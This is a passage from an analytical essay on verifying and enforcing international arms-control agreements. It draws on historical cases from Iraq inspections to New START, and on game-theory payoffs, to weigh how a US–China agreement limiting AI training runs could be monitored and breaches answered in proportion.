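Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Full inspection would therefore have shown his enemies how to reach him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide, a false alarm in the terms of the example, and the United States invaded in 2003.

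Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because spies and newspapers could follow their construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces because conscripts could become soldiers quickly and civilian factories could switch to warplanes. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had done in Germany after 1919, but Britain didn't want anyone to see how weak its defences were. The First Lord of the Admiralty referred to the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspections had revealed this weakness, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to protect it.

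During the Cold War, a 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but reveal more American secrets. Negotiations for a missile freeze failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success of SALT I to better satellites. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then accepted access to a single production facility. A sensor there could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The Soviet leadership concluded that its military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

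The evidence from each negotiation is persuasive, particularly the British cabinet papers. It is less clear how often the trade-off decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming over two centuries, but finding the problem in three large rivalries does not show that it prevented most of the agreements that never happened. The SALT record suggests that states sometimes avoid deep limits because they want the weapons.

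The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain, so their model probably understates the difficulty of sustaining one on AI.

### What inspectors could learn about AI

Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be hardest for capabilities that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian ones. They give cyber weapons as an example, in contrast to warships. AI has some features of both cyber weapons and warships.

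Large amounts of compute are relatively easy to observe. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips use roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, as much as about ten thousand American homes. One hundred use about 140 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket. To find smaller clusters, Scher and colleagues propose combining records of chip sales and electricity use with intelligence reports, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. No AI agreement has yet tested these methods. Even after finding the chips, inspectors would need access to the site, or to equipment inside it, to tell training from ordinary commercial use.

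Research on algorithms is much harder to see, because developing a better training method may take only a few people and a modest number of chips. Scher and colleagues would enforce their proposed limits on such research through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

Outsiders can learn little about American AI companies even when the companies cooperate. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described on the blog Planned Obsolescence how METR reviewed risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify each question by its link to the risk that companies could lose control of their models, and it could not ask open questions such as how a company trained its models. Company lawyers and communications staff vetted the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the researcher compared this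 to checking a building's security by asking the owners if they know of any unlocked doors. A Chinese inspector would probably learn less, unless an agreement forced companies to reveal more.

So detection rates might be closer to the top of the table for large training runs and closer to the bottom for research. That is a guess, because nobody can measure these rates without knowing how much cheating went unseen. But it suggests that an agreement on compute could survive with mild punishments, while a ban on research might need severe ones. False alarms are also likely in research, because permitted work on safety or efficiency can look much like banned work.

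#### What an inspection could give away

An inspector who looked closely enough to catch secret research could learn several things that the host would want to hide:

- Model weights are the most dangerous to expose, because a copy of them is the capability itself. A missile inspector could learn about a missile but could not take it home.
- A new algorithm may be simple enough to remember, and an inspector can't be made to forget it.
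- Military and intelligence agencies may run their own work on the same clusters as commercial customers. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where other secrets share a site with the thing being inspected.
- A complete list of data centres would tell an enemy which ones to sabotage.

The two countries would have different reasons to object to inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are safer for an open society whose relevant facilities are privately owned, which describes the United States better than China. But American companies have more technology worth stealing. Chinese officials might worry more about exposing military projects or revealing a shortage of chips, much as Britain worried about revealing how little it had. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

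An AI equivalent of the INF sensor would confirm that a cluster was running only approved models, without revealing the models or the customers' data, but each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether each side was complying could also help, but Coe and Vaynman note that a state may fear that its rival will penetrate the inspectorate, as the CIA did in Iraq. Better sensors could allow each side to monitor the other from a distance. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which looks at technologies such as small satellites and AI, warns that the same advances can improve espionage, so they don't necessarily make arms control easier.

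Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, proposes "total research transparency", under which everyone could see nearly anything that any one AI researcher can see, including training code and experimental results. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected. The METR researcher thinks this would make compliance almost trivial to check, since competitors would have the expertise and the incentive to spot violations.

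The same METR researcher says total transparency would require forcing the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States to give up much of its lead. In that respect it resembles the leader's half of Stafford and Trager's bargain, except that every other country would get the technology too. The researcher expects that governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

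### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded the weapons programme it already had. From the early 1970s, much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its peak. They bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics, and they built a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have produced anthrax by the ton in wartime. Vaccine research and drug production gave them plausible reasons to own the equipment.

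The signs of cheating were ambiguous. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at the laboratory, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, examined the Soviet explanation in the 1980s and found it plausible. He later led the team that showed the victims had been downwind of the laboratory. In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in South-East Asia, citing a "yellow rain" that many scientists came to think was bee droppings. This probable false alarm made other American accusations easier to dismiss.

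Clear evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British officials privately confronted Moscow, and Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in 1992. The US State Department has said in recent years that it believes Russia still has an offensive programme.

Better detection might not have stopped the cheating, because the United States had no matching punishment to threaten. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union could therefore expect that the United States would not resume its own programme even if it discovered the cheating. Because Moscow had almost no retaliation in kind to fear, no rate of detection would have made the threat of reciprocity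 work. Washington could have retaliated in other areas, such as trade or nuclear talks, but it had its own interests in those.

Soviet officials may also have thought they were the ones reciprocating. Defectors said that Soviet scientists' superiors had told them the American renunciation was a trick. Without inspections, the United States had no convincing way to show otherwise.

Civilian work can hide forbidden work in AI research, much as it can in biology. But the threat of reciprocity should be stronger in AI, because an American government that caught China racing would want to race too. A secret AI programme might also change the balance of power, which the Soviet biological weapons programme isn't known to have done. A state therefore has more to gain from cheating on AI than on biological weapons, but also more to lose if its rival finds out.

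### The case for talking without signing

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute a week before a Trump–Xi summit, opposes any formal agreement on AI, arguing that binding commitments would restrain only the side that keeps them. It supports talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, and cites the Cold War hotline as a model. As warnings, it cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan left openly after the other navies had planned around its limits, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke in secret. It blames both failures on the fact that compliance was hard to verify and defecting carried little penalty.

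It argues that AI is worse in both respects, because it has no equivalent of naval tonnage to count and permitted research looks the same as forbidden research. It also argues that finance ministries should not set technical norms, and objects to Bessent leading the American side and to Beijing sending diplomats instead of engineers to the talks launched in 2023.

The naval treaty doesn't fit this diagnosis. Coe and Vaynman chose it as an example of easy verification, and Japan gave two years' notice of its withdrawal instead of cheating. The limits held down spending on large warships for over a decade. R Street is right, though, that a state that has organised itself around a limit may be slow to recover when its rival leaves.

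The Biological Weapons Convention supports R Street better, but only as evidence against treaties without inspections or credible penalties. Proposals such as that of Scher and colleagues are based on counting chips and FLOP, so they are less affected by the difficulty of relating a model's size to its capability, which R Street stresses. R Street's claim that permitted and forbidden research look alike is harder to answer.

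With Gan's payoffs, the United States would lose much less by trusting a cheat than it would gain from a real agreement. Suppose China raced in secret from the first round, and the United States held back until the first alarm and then raced. The United States would lose about 0.65 in total if it had a 60 per cent chance of detecting the breach in each round, and about 2.8 if the chance was 10 per cent. If China complied, an agreement that ended at the first alarm would still be worth 15.4 more to the United States than a race. The United States should therefore sign if it thinks the chance that China will comply is at least 4 per cent with the higher detection rate, or 15 per cent with the lower one. Both thresholds would be higher if cheating could give China a decisive lead.

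R Street would probably reject the payoffs themselves. It warns that other countries would use American restraint to catch up with or overtake the United States, and it does not mention any catastrophe that a race might cause. Without that danger, as in the earlier example of a leader and a laggard, the United States would have reason to refuse equal limits even if it could see everything China did.

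## Answering a suspected breach in proportion

A government that signs an AI agreement will sooner or later see a sign of cheating and have to decide how to respond. Too weak a response invites more cheating, while too harsh a response may destroy an agreement that the other side was keeping. The earlier calculation of the losses from false alarms assumed that both states could see an alarm and would then follow a fixed punishment, but in most real disputes each side judges the other from its own evidence.

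### Rules for responding

The grim strategy makes the strongest threat but turns a single mistake into a permanent race. Tit for tat looks safer because it returns to restraint as soon as the other side does. But one misread signal can trap two players who both follow it. Suppose that both hold back in round 1, but Washington wrongly concludes that China raced:

| Round | Both follow tit for tat strictly | China lets the first retaliation pass |
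|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both hold back, but the US misreads China | Both hold back, but the US misreads China |
| 2 | US races, China holds back | US races, China holds back |
| 3 | US holds back, China races | Both hold back |
| 4 | US races, China holds back | Both hold back |
| 5 | US holds back, China races | Both hold back |

In the middle column, each side only copies the other's last move. China sees the American racing in round 2 as unprovoked and races in response in round 3. By then Washington has returned to restraint because it saw China hold back, so it takes China's response for a second unprovoked breach. With Gan's payoffs, each state alternates between 3.2 and 0.6 and averages 1.9 a round, compared with 2.5 under restraint. A second false alarm during the feud would leave both racing in every round, and neither would stop unless it mistook the other's racing for restraint.

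One act of forgiveness ends the feud in the right-hand column. Generous tit for tat allows for this by overlooking some breaches at random. If each side overlooks one in three, a misread signal leads to two acts of retaliation on average before one side overlooks a breach. Too much generosity would make cheating worthwhile. At δ = 0.9, a state gains 0.7 from a one-round breach and loses 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 if the other side retaliates a round later, so the other side has to answer at least 41 per cent of breaches to deter them. If it missed some breaches, it would have to answer a larger share of those it detected.

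Under contrite tit for tat, a player that races by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without answering it, and both players then return to restraint. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared this strategy with generous tit for tat using tournaments, simulations and theory. They found that the generous version did very well against players that had not adapted to errors, but that the contrite version was even better at restoring cooperation quickly against players that had.

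Contrition, meaning that the side at fault accepts retaliation without hitting back, can work when a government makes a mistake in carrying out a choice. For example, if a Chinese company started a forbidden training run that Beijing had not approved, both governments could agree that China was at fault, and Beijing could accept an American reply. Contrition doesn't help if Washington has misread an electricity bill as evidence of a breach, because each government thinks the other owes the apology. It helps only after China has shown Washington the mistake, because the United States can then let China's retaliation pass.

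States can also choose the size of a response. George Downs and David Rocke's 1990 book *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* studies rivals that bargain through the weapons they build, each with only a rough idea of what the other is building. A state in that position can limit the damage from a misreading by matching only part of what it thinks it saw. Suppose Washington wrongly detects a breach of 100 units and each side matches half of the other's last move. The replies are 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, which add up to 100. If each side matches 80 per cent, the replies add up to 400, and if each matches in full, the total grows without limit.

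If payoffs change in proportion to the size of a breach, the smallest reply that deters cheating is again 41 per cent of the breach. So on Gan's numbers, a wide range of replies, from 41 per cent to just under a full match, deter a breach and still let retaliation started by mistake die out.

### Three meanings of proportion

A state could reply in proportion by matching the act, answering one forbidden training run with one of its own. It could instead remove the offender's gain, leaving the offender no better off than if it had complied. Or it could make the reply just large enough to deter the next breach, which means the reply must exceed the gain if some breaches go undetected.

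These standards can require very different replies. Take a breach that is one-tenth of the way from restraint to racing. In an ordinary case it brings the offender a tenth of the usual gain, or 0.07. In an unlucky case, the same small breach produces a discovery worth 1.0:

| | Ordinary small breach | Small breach with a valuable discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Offender's gain | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Harm to the offender from matching the act once | 0.19 | 0.19 |
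| Harm needed to remove the gain | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Harm needed to deter, if the victim detects 60% of breaches | 0.12 | 1.67 |

A reply that matches the breach is more than enough to deter an ordinary violation, but far too little to deter one that brings a large gain. To deter the second kind, a state would have to do almost nine times as much harm as a matching reply would, and the offender could fairly call that an escalation. Such breaches are more likely with AI than they were with missiles, since one extra missile rarely changed much but one training run might produce a new capability.

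International law offers only partial guidance. The UN's International Law Commission wrote in 2001 that a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, and that a state may use one only to bring the offender back into compliance. But the injury from a secret AI breakthrough could be large and hard to measure, and a response meant to deter future breaches starts to look like punishment rather than an effort to restore compliance.

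### Four disputes over nuclear weapons

American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. It stood deep inside the country and faced across Siberia, which broke the ABM Treaty's rule on early-warning radars. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. Washington stayed in the treaty and did not build a forbidden radar of its own. It kept raising the radar in talks, publicly called it a violation, and made clear it would not sign a new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. Moscow halted construction in 1987, agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and admitted the following month that it had broken the treaty.

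The United States could wait because a single unfinished radar did not give the Soviet Union a working missile defence. It could also withhold the strategic arms treaty, which Mikhail Gorbachev wanted. His reforms probably mattered at least as much as the American pressure, because a government that was exposing its predecessors' mistakes found it easier to admit this one.

Reagan responded differently when he abandoned the SALT limits in May 1986. He had complained about a new type of Soviet missile and the encryption of test signals, among other things. The United States did not respond in kind. In November it exceeded a SALT II limit by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. The step was small in military terms, but it gave up the limit itself, with no stated condition for returning to it. Moscow said it would keep to the limits for the time being, so the American step did not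 start a race, but it didn't settle the complaints either.

A limited reply failed under the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles. The two sides discussed the accusations in the treaty's commission. In late 2017 Washington sanctioned two Russian companies and began research on a comparable missile, which the treaty allowed as long as the missile was not tested. Russia had reportedly begun deploying its own missile by then, and it did not give it up.

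The United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in February 2019, as did Russia, and withdrew that August. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles where the United States had not, then dropped that promise in August 2025, after the United States had sent a launcher to the Philippines. Matching Russia's violation had little chance of bringing Russia back into compliance, because an American missile ready to deploy was years away. The treaty had also lost value for both sides because China was free to build the missiles they had given up, which American officials cited as a further reason to leave.

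#### Withholding New START data

The most careful attempt at a matched response came under New START, the successor to START I. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. After the invasion of Ukraine, the dispute went through these stages, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023):

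| Date | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Refuses an American inspection | Continues to offer access to Russian inspectors |
| February 2023 | Declares the treaty suspended and stops sending notifications | Calls the suspension legally invalid |
| 30 March 2023 | Withholds its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces | Withholds its own data |
| 1 June 2023 | Does not return to compliance | Withholds notifications and missile-test data, and revokes Russian inspectors' visas |

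On 29 March a senior Russian diplomat confirmed that Moscow would no longer share information about its nuclear forces, as Isachenkov reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (2023). Washington told Moscow about each countermeasure in advance, called the steps "proportionate, reversible", and promised to reverse them if Russia complied. It kept to the limits on warheads and launchers, continued to give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and published its totals in May while withholding the details.

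The June measures almost exactly matched what Russia had done, but they did not restore compliance. Russia "refused to change their current course" in talks before the measures, according to a US official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Russia had tied its suspension to Western support for Ukraine, so losing American data took away little of what it hoped to gain.

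The matching did keep the dispute away from the limits. The US government later concluded that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but it had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale activity above the limits, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The uncertainty about small excesses came from the loss of inspections and data. When two states each respond to the other's secrecy by sharing less, false alarms become more likely.

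In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called it a good idea, but Washington never formally replied, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Trump said it was "being grossly violated" and that experts should work on a better one (quoted in NIPP, 2026, an American think tank). Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that its expiry would not start an arms race, since Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023. He was right about the data and inspections, but his own government had assessed that Russia broadly kept to the limits, which were the part of the treaty that restrained an arms race.

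The United States and Russia have since relied on the kind of tacit restraint that followed SALT, with less to support it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Russia would observe New START's limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. A Russian spokesman confirmed reports that the two sides had discussed a six-month informal understanding. American officials did not, and one denied that there was any such "gentlemen's agreement", according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance*.

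In August Russia said it was still within the limits, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The United States has not promised to stay within them. Its air force has said that, if ordered, it could put more warheads on its 400 land-based missiles, which carry one each, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. In October Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue on strategic stability, according to Vedomosti, another Russian newspaper.

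Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable for the talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

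Replying in kind did not restore compliance in any of these disputes. Only the Soviet Union reversed its breach, at Krasnoyarsk, after the United States had withheld a future treaty that Moscow wanted. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a state should keep in reserve some benefits that it can suspend.

### A ladder for AI

The New START steps worked as a ladder, which let Washington respond without having to choose at once between doing nothing and leaving the treaty. A similar ladder for an AI agreement that limits training runs might have five steps:

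| Step | What prompts it | What the state does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | An unexplained sign, such as a jump in a data centre's electricity use | Asks for an explanation within days | A convincing answer |
| Inspection | No answer, or an implausible one | Asks to visit the site, and for the cluster to stop in the meantime | Access that clears up the doubt |
| Suspended benefits | Refusal of access | Halts chip sales or other concessions | Access to the site |
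| Matched, limited resumption | Strong evidence of a forbidden run | Announces one training run no larger than the suspected one, with an end date | The offender stops and lets the reply pass |
| Full resumption | Repeated breaches, or signs of a breakout | Ends its own restraint | A new agreement |

The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September could carry the query once it is operating, although nobody has said that it covers suspected breaches. Monitoring should continue at every step except the last. The New START countermeasures cut off information because Russia had done the same, but a state that suspends inspections to punish cheating also loses its best evidence that the cheating has stopped.

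A ladder of responses also makes small breaches easier to answer. In the earlier example of ten equal steps from restraint to racing, a state that could only end the agreement tolerated the first seven. A state with a small reply available can answer the first step, because the reply does it little harm and doesn't put the whole agreement at risk. But an offender may keep committing small breaches, accepting occasional queries and lost chip shipments in exchange for a steady advantage. Fixed deadlines would help, as would a rule that the response to a repeated breach starts one step higher on the ladder.

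The faster a training run finishes, the less of the ladder of responses a state could use. Ten thousand H100 chips would take a little over a day to perform 10²⁴ operations. A forbidden run just above the ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues could therefore finish before a query reached the other capital, and any response would come after the model was trained. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips about four months, which is long enough to ask a question, make a visit and reach a decision. If a government suspected a breakout and had only weeks to respond, it would probably go straight to the strongest response.

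In the fourth step, the victim answers a forbidden run with one of its own, which may not remove the offender's gain. If the offender's run led to a valuable discovery, the victim could demand that the offender share it instead. This would restore the balance, much as the leader's transfers do in Stafford and Trager's bargain, and would avoid a second dangerous run. The offender might refuse or share only part of what it had learned, and the victim could struggle to tell whether it had received everything.

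### Knowledge that nobody can hand back

Washington could have restored New START's data exchange within days, and either side can remove warheads it has added to a missile. A brief resumption of AI training, however, might have permanent effects, because a state can't unlearn a better algorithm or prove that it has deleted a model.

Barnett points out that deletion is difficult partly because ordinary training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded everything, a developer could try to extract the weights from its own hardware, which would be easier for it than for an outsider. He concludes that if a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, the response should at least include monitoring how that developer uses its chips, and that even this might come too late to catch a copy.

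This objection is strongest when the agreement bans models that are dangerous in themselves. If China trained one and the United States matched it, two would exist, and both countries would need intrusive monitoring for years. The objection is weaker when the ceiling sits well below the dangerous level, because a matched run would then produce a model that both countries could tolerate. A wide safety margin would therefore make proportionate punishment possible. With a ceiling just below the danger point, the victim would have to suspend benefits, demand that the results be shared, or fully resume the restricted work. A state can also carry out a matched run with methods it already knows, on a scale it has already reached, which would answer the breach while adding little new knowledge.

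### Punishments that hurt the punisher

Farrell and Maskin raised another objection, that both sides would rather renegotiate than carry out a punishment that hurts them both. At δ = 0.9, one round of mutual racing followed by restraint is worth 23.5 to each state, while forgetting the breach is worth 25. In a 1994 article, the economist Scott Barrett applied the same test to environmental treaties, asking whether countries would give up their own pollution cuts to punish a country that cheated. He found that self-enforcing agreements can often achieve little when many countries share a problem, though two countries are the easiest case.

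Unequal punishment can solve the problem. Suppose that after a breach the offender holds back for one round while the victim races, and then both return to restraint. At δ = 0.9, the victim gets 3.2 + 22.5 = 25.7, more than the 25 it would get from forgetting the breach, so it has no reason to renegotiate. The offender gets 0.6 + 22.5 = 23.1 if it accepts the punishment. If it refuses, it gets 1.0 now and faces the same punishment a round later, for a total of 21.8. Breaching and then accepting the punishment is worth 24.0, less than the 25 from complying, so a state that expects the punishment does better to comply. Contrite tit for tat produces the same sequence after a mistake.

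The solution has weaknesses in an AI race. Both sides must agree on who the offender is, and a state that has set off a false alarm has no reason to do penance. The offender must also be willing to let its rival race alone, which it would refuse to do if a round were long enough for the rival to gain a decisive lead. The offender would more readily accept a single capped run by the victim than a round in which the victim races freely.

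The victim must also be willing to race. Gan's payoff of 3.2 includes the extra danger of a catastrophe, but a government that feared AI more would value racing alone less than mutual restraint and would rather let the breach pass. A rival that took the danger less seriously could then cheat and expect to get away with it. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce an agreement. That is plausible for sanctions or even force, but the same worry makes them less likely to enforce it by racing. A state that had held back for years might also be unable to restart quickly enough for the threat to matter, and Gan derives a condition for when it could.

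Threatening to sabotage the rival's project avoids some of these difficulties. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI should expect rivals to disable its project, first through cyberattacks and covert interference with training runs, and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. Successful sabotage would take away the offender's gain without producing a second dangerous model, so a government that feared AI could threaten sabotage more believably than it could threaten to race. But the saboteur must find the project in time, which is hardest for the small clusters and algorithmic research that inspectors would also miss. The offender could also recover using copies of the weights held elsewhere. And a false alarm would lead one nuclear power to attack another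 that had kept its word, whereas a mistaken query would cause a few days of embarrassment and a mistaken matched run could stop on its announced date.

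## Reputation and domestic political costs

Most of the penalties discussed so far come from the rival, which has to detect the breach and be willing to race or sabotage in reply. A government that breaks an agreement may also face penalties that don't depend on the rival's response. Other states may trust it less the next time it wants something from them. Voters or powerful insiders may punish the leader. Agencies and companies that have organised their work around the agreement may fight to keep it.

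Suppose these costs add up to F for a state that races while its rival complies. Racing then brings 3.2 − F in a single round of Gan's game, so any F above 0.7 makes holding back the better reply and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A decisive lead is much harder to offset. In the earlier example of a lead worth 10 a round at δ = 0.9, an F of 1.0 would raise the highest tolerable chance of a decisive breakout only from 16 to 17 per cent. Raising it to 30 per cent would take an F of about 11.5, nearly eight times a state's gain from one round of mutual restraint over mutual racing.

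### What a good name is worth

The legal scholar Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that a reputation for keeping promises is valuable because it makes a state's later promises more believable, which lets it win larger concessions in return. In his model, other states estimate how much each government would give up to keep its word. Suppose they think one state would forgo a gain of up to 1.0 and another up to 0.5. If breaking an agreement would bring 0.7, they expect the first state to comply and the second to cheat. A state's reputation changes only if it does something they did not expect.

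A state therefore can't earn trust by promising what it would do anyway. Guzman's example is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. By the same logic, the AI incident channel would do little for either country's reputation. The model also assumes that observers know what a state would gain by cheating, and that gain is much harder to judge for AI.

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that reputational effects are narrower than most scholars assume. States comply with some treaties more than others, whereas they would comply about equally with all of them if every breach damaged their reputation everywhere. Downs and Jones attribute the difference to shocks that make some agreements harder to keep but not others. A mild recession may tempt a government to raise tariffs without affecting its promises on pesticides.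 Other states should therefore lower their trust only for agreements that are exposed to similar shocks and that the offender values no more than the one it broke. A state that abandons an agreement it values highly will probably abandon less valued ones of the same kind, but abandoning a less valued one doesn't imply that it will abandon those it values highly.

They also distinguish lost trust from coercion. A government that doubts another's reliability protects itself where the next breach would hurt it most, while a government trying to change the other's behaviour cuts cooperation where the offender would suffer most. If Washington answered Chinese cheating on AI with tariffs, that would be coercion, and would be little evidence of whether it still trusted China on trade.

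Guzman accepts that states may have several reputations, but replies that a state with a good reputation in one field still has a reason to protect it there. He claims only that reputation tips close decisions, so the two sides differ mainly over how much of a state's conduct it can explain. Another legal scholar, Rachel Brewster, thinks he expects too much of reputation, partly because a leader who breaks a promise may have left office before the country suffers the consequences. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, argues that a breach in security matters, where exclusion from future treaties may seem a minor penalty, can also mark the violator as a threat that other states should prepare against.

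### Two American exits

The United States has left two major security agreements this century while its partners were broadly complying. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He used the treaty's exit clause, so this was not a violation, but Moscow had wanted to keep the treaty.

The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did little immediate damage. President Putin called it a mistake but said that it didn't threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, before the United States had formally left, he and President Bush signed a new treaty to cut each side's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, a 1993 treaty that had never entered into force. The longer-term damage was mostly limited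 to nuclear arms control. When Russia signed New START in 2010, it declared that it might leave if American missile defences grew enough to threaten its forces. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to the withdrawal, though he may have wanted them anyway.

The Iran nuclear deal is harder to reconcile with the view that reputation matters little. Under the 2015 agreement with the United States, China, Russia and three European powers, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then exceeded them step by step.

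When President Biden tried to revive the Iran nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. American officials said they couldn't bind Biden's successors. The talks failed for other reasons too, including a dispute over traces of undeclared uranium, but the request shows that Iran distrusted the American political system as well as Trump.

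Other governments drew a much weaker lesson from the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal. Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, met Trump in Singapore five weeks later. China, itself a party to the Iran deal, still signed a trade agreement with Trump in January 2020. By the economist Chad Bown's count, China then bought none of the extra $200 billion of American exports it had promised, yet Washington agreed to the trade truce of 2025.

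This pattern fits Downs and Jones fairly well, since the damage stayed mostly with the same partner or the same subject, but it is not very reassuring for AI. A trade truce is easy to suspend when the other side cheats, but Iran had given up things that took years to rebuild, while the United States could restore its sanctions with a signature. If China gave up months of AI progress in return for looser chip controls, its position would be closer to Iran's.

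Domestic opposition did not stop the United States from leaving either the ABM Treaty or the Iran deal. In 1999 the Senate had voted 97 to 3 for a policy of deploying a national missile defence, and Bush's approval rating was above 80 per cent in the months after the September 11 attacks. In May 2018 a CNN poll found that 63 per cent of Americans wanted to stay in the Iran deal, but Trump's approval rating hardly changed when he left it. He had campaigned against the deal, so leaving kept a promise to his voters, although it broke a US commitment to Iran. Boeing lost a contract it had valued at $16.6 billion to sell 80 aircraft to Iran's national airline, but couldn't change the decision.

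### The argument for audience costs

The theory that leaders pay at home for breaking their word comes from Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. It concerns threats made in a crisis, and it rests on four premises:

1. A crisis takes place in public, and at each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate.
2. A leader who backs down pays an audience cost at home, on top of losing whatever was in dispute, and this cost grows as the confrontation goes on.
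3. Some governments pay more than others. Elected leaders should pay the most.
4. The opponent can see all this.

A leader who keeps escalating reveals determination, because a bluffer would be adding to the audience costs of backing down for no gain. Escalation can also create determination by making retreat worse for the leader than fighting. Fearon concludes that the side with larger audience costs is less likely to back down, and that democracies can more easily make others believe them.

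The same reasoning could apply to restraint. A U.S. president who publicly signed a limit on AI would find it politically harder to race later, so Beijing could trust the signature more.

### The evidence, mostly American

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of these costs, using experiments inside opinion surveys. Tomz told more than 1,100 American adults about one foreign country invading another. In one version, the president said from the start that the United States would stay out. In the other, he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The outcome was the same in both versions, but about half of the people who read about the empty threat disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with about a third of the others. The effect appeared throughout the population, especially among the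 politically active, and increased with the level of escalation.

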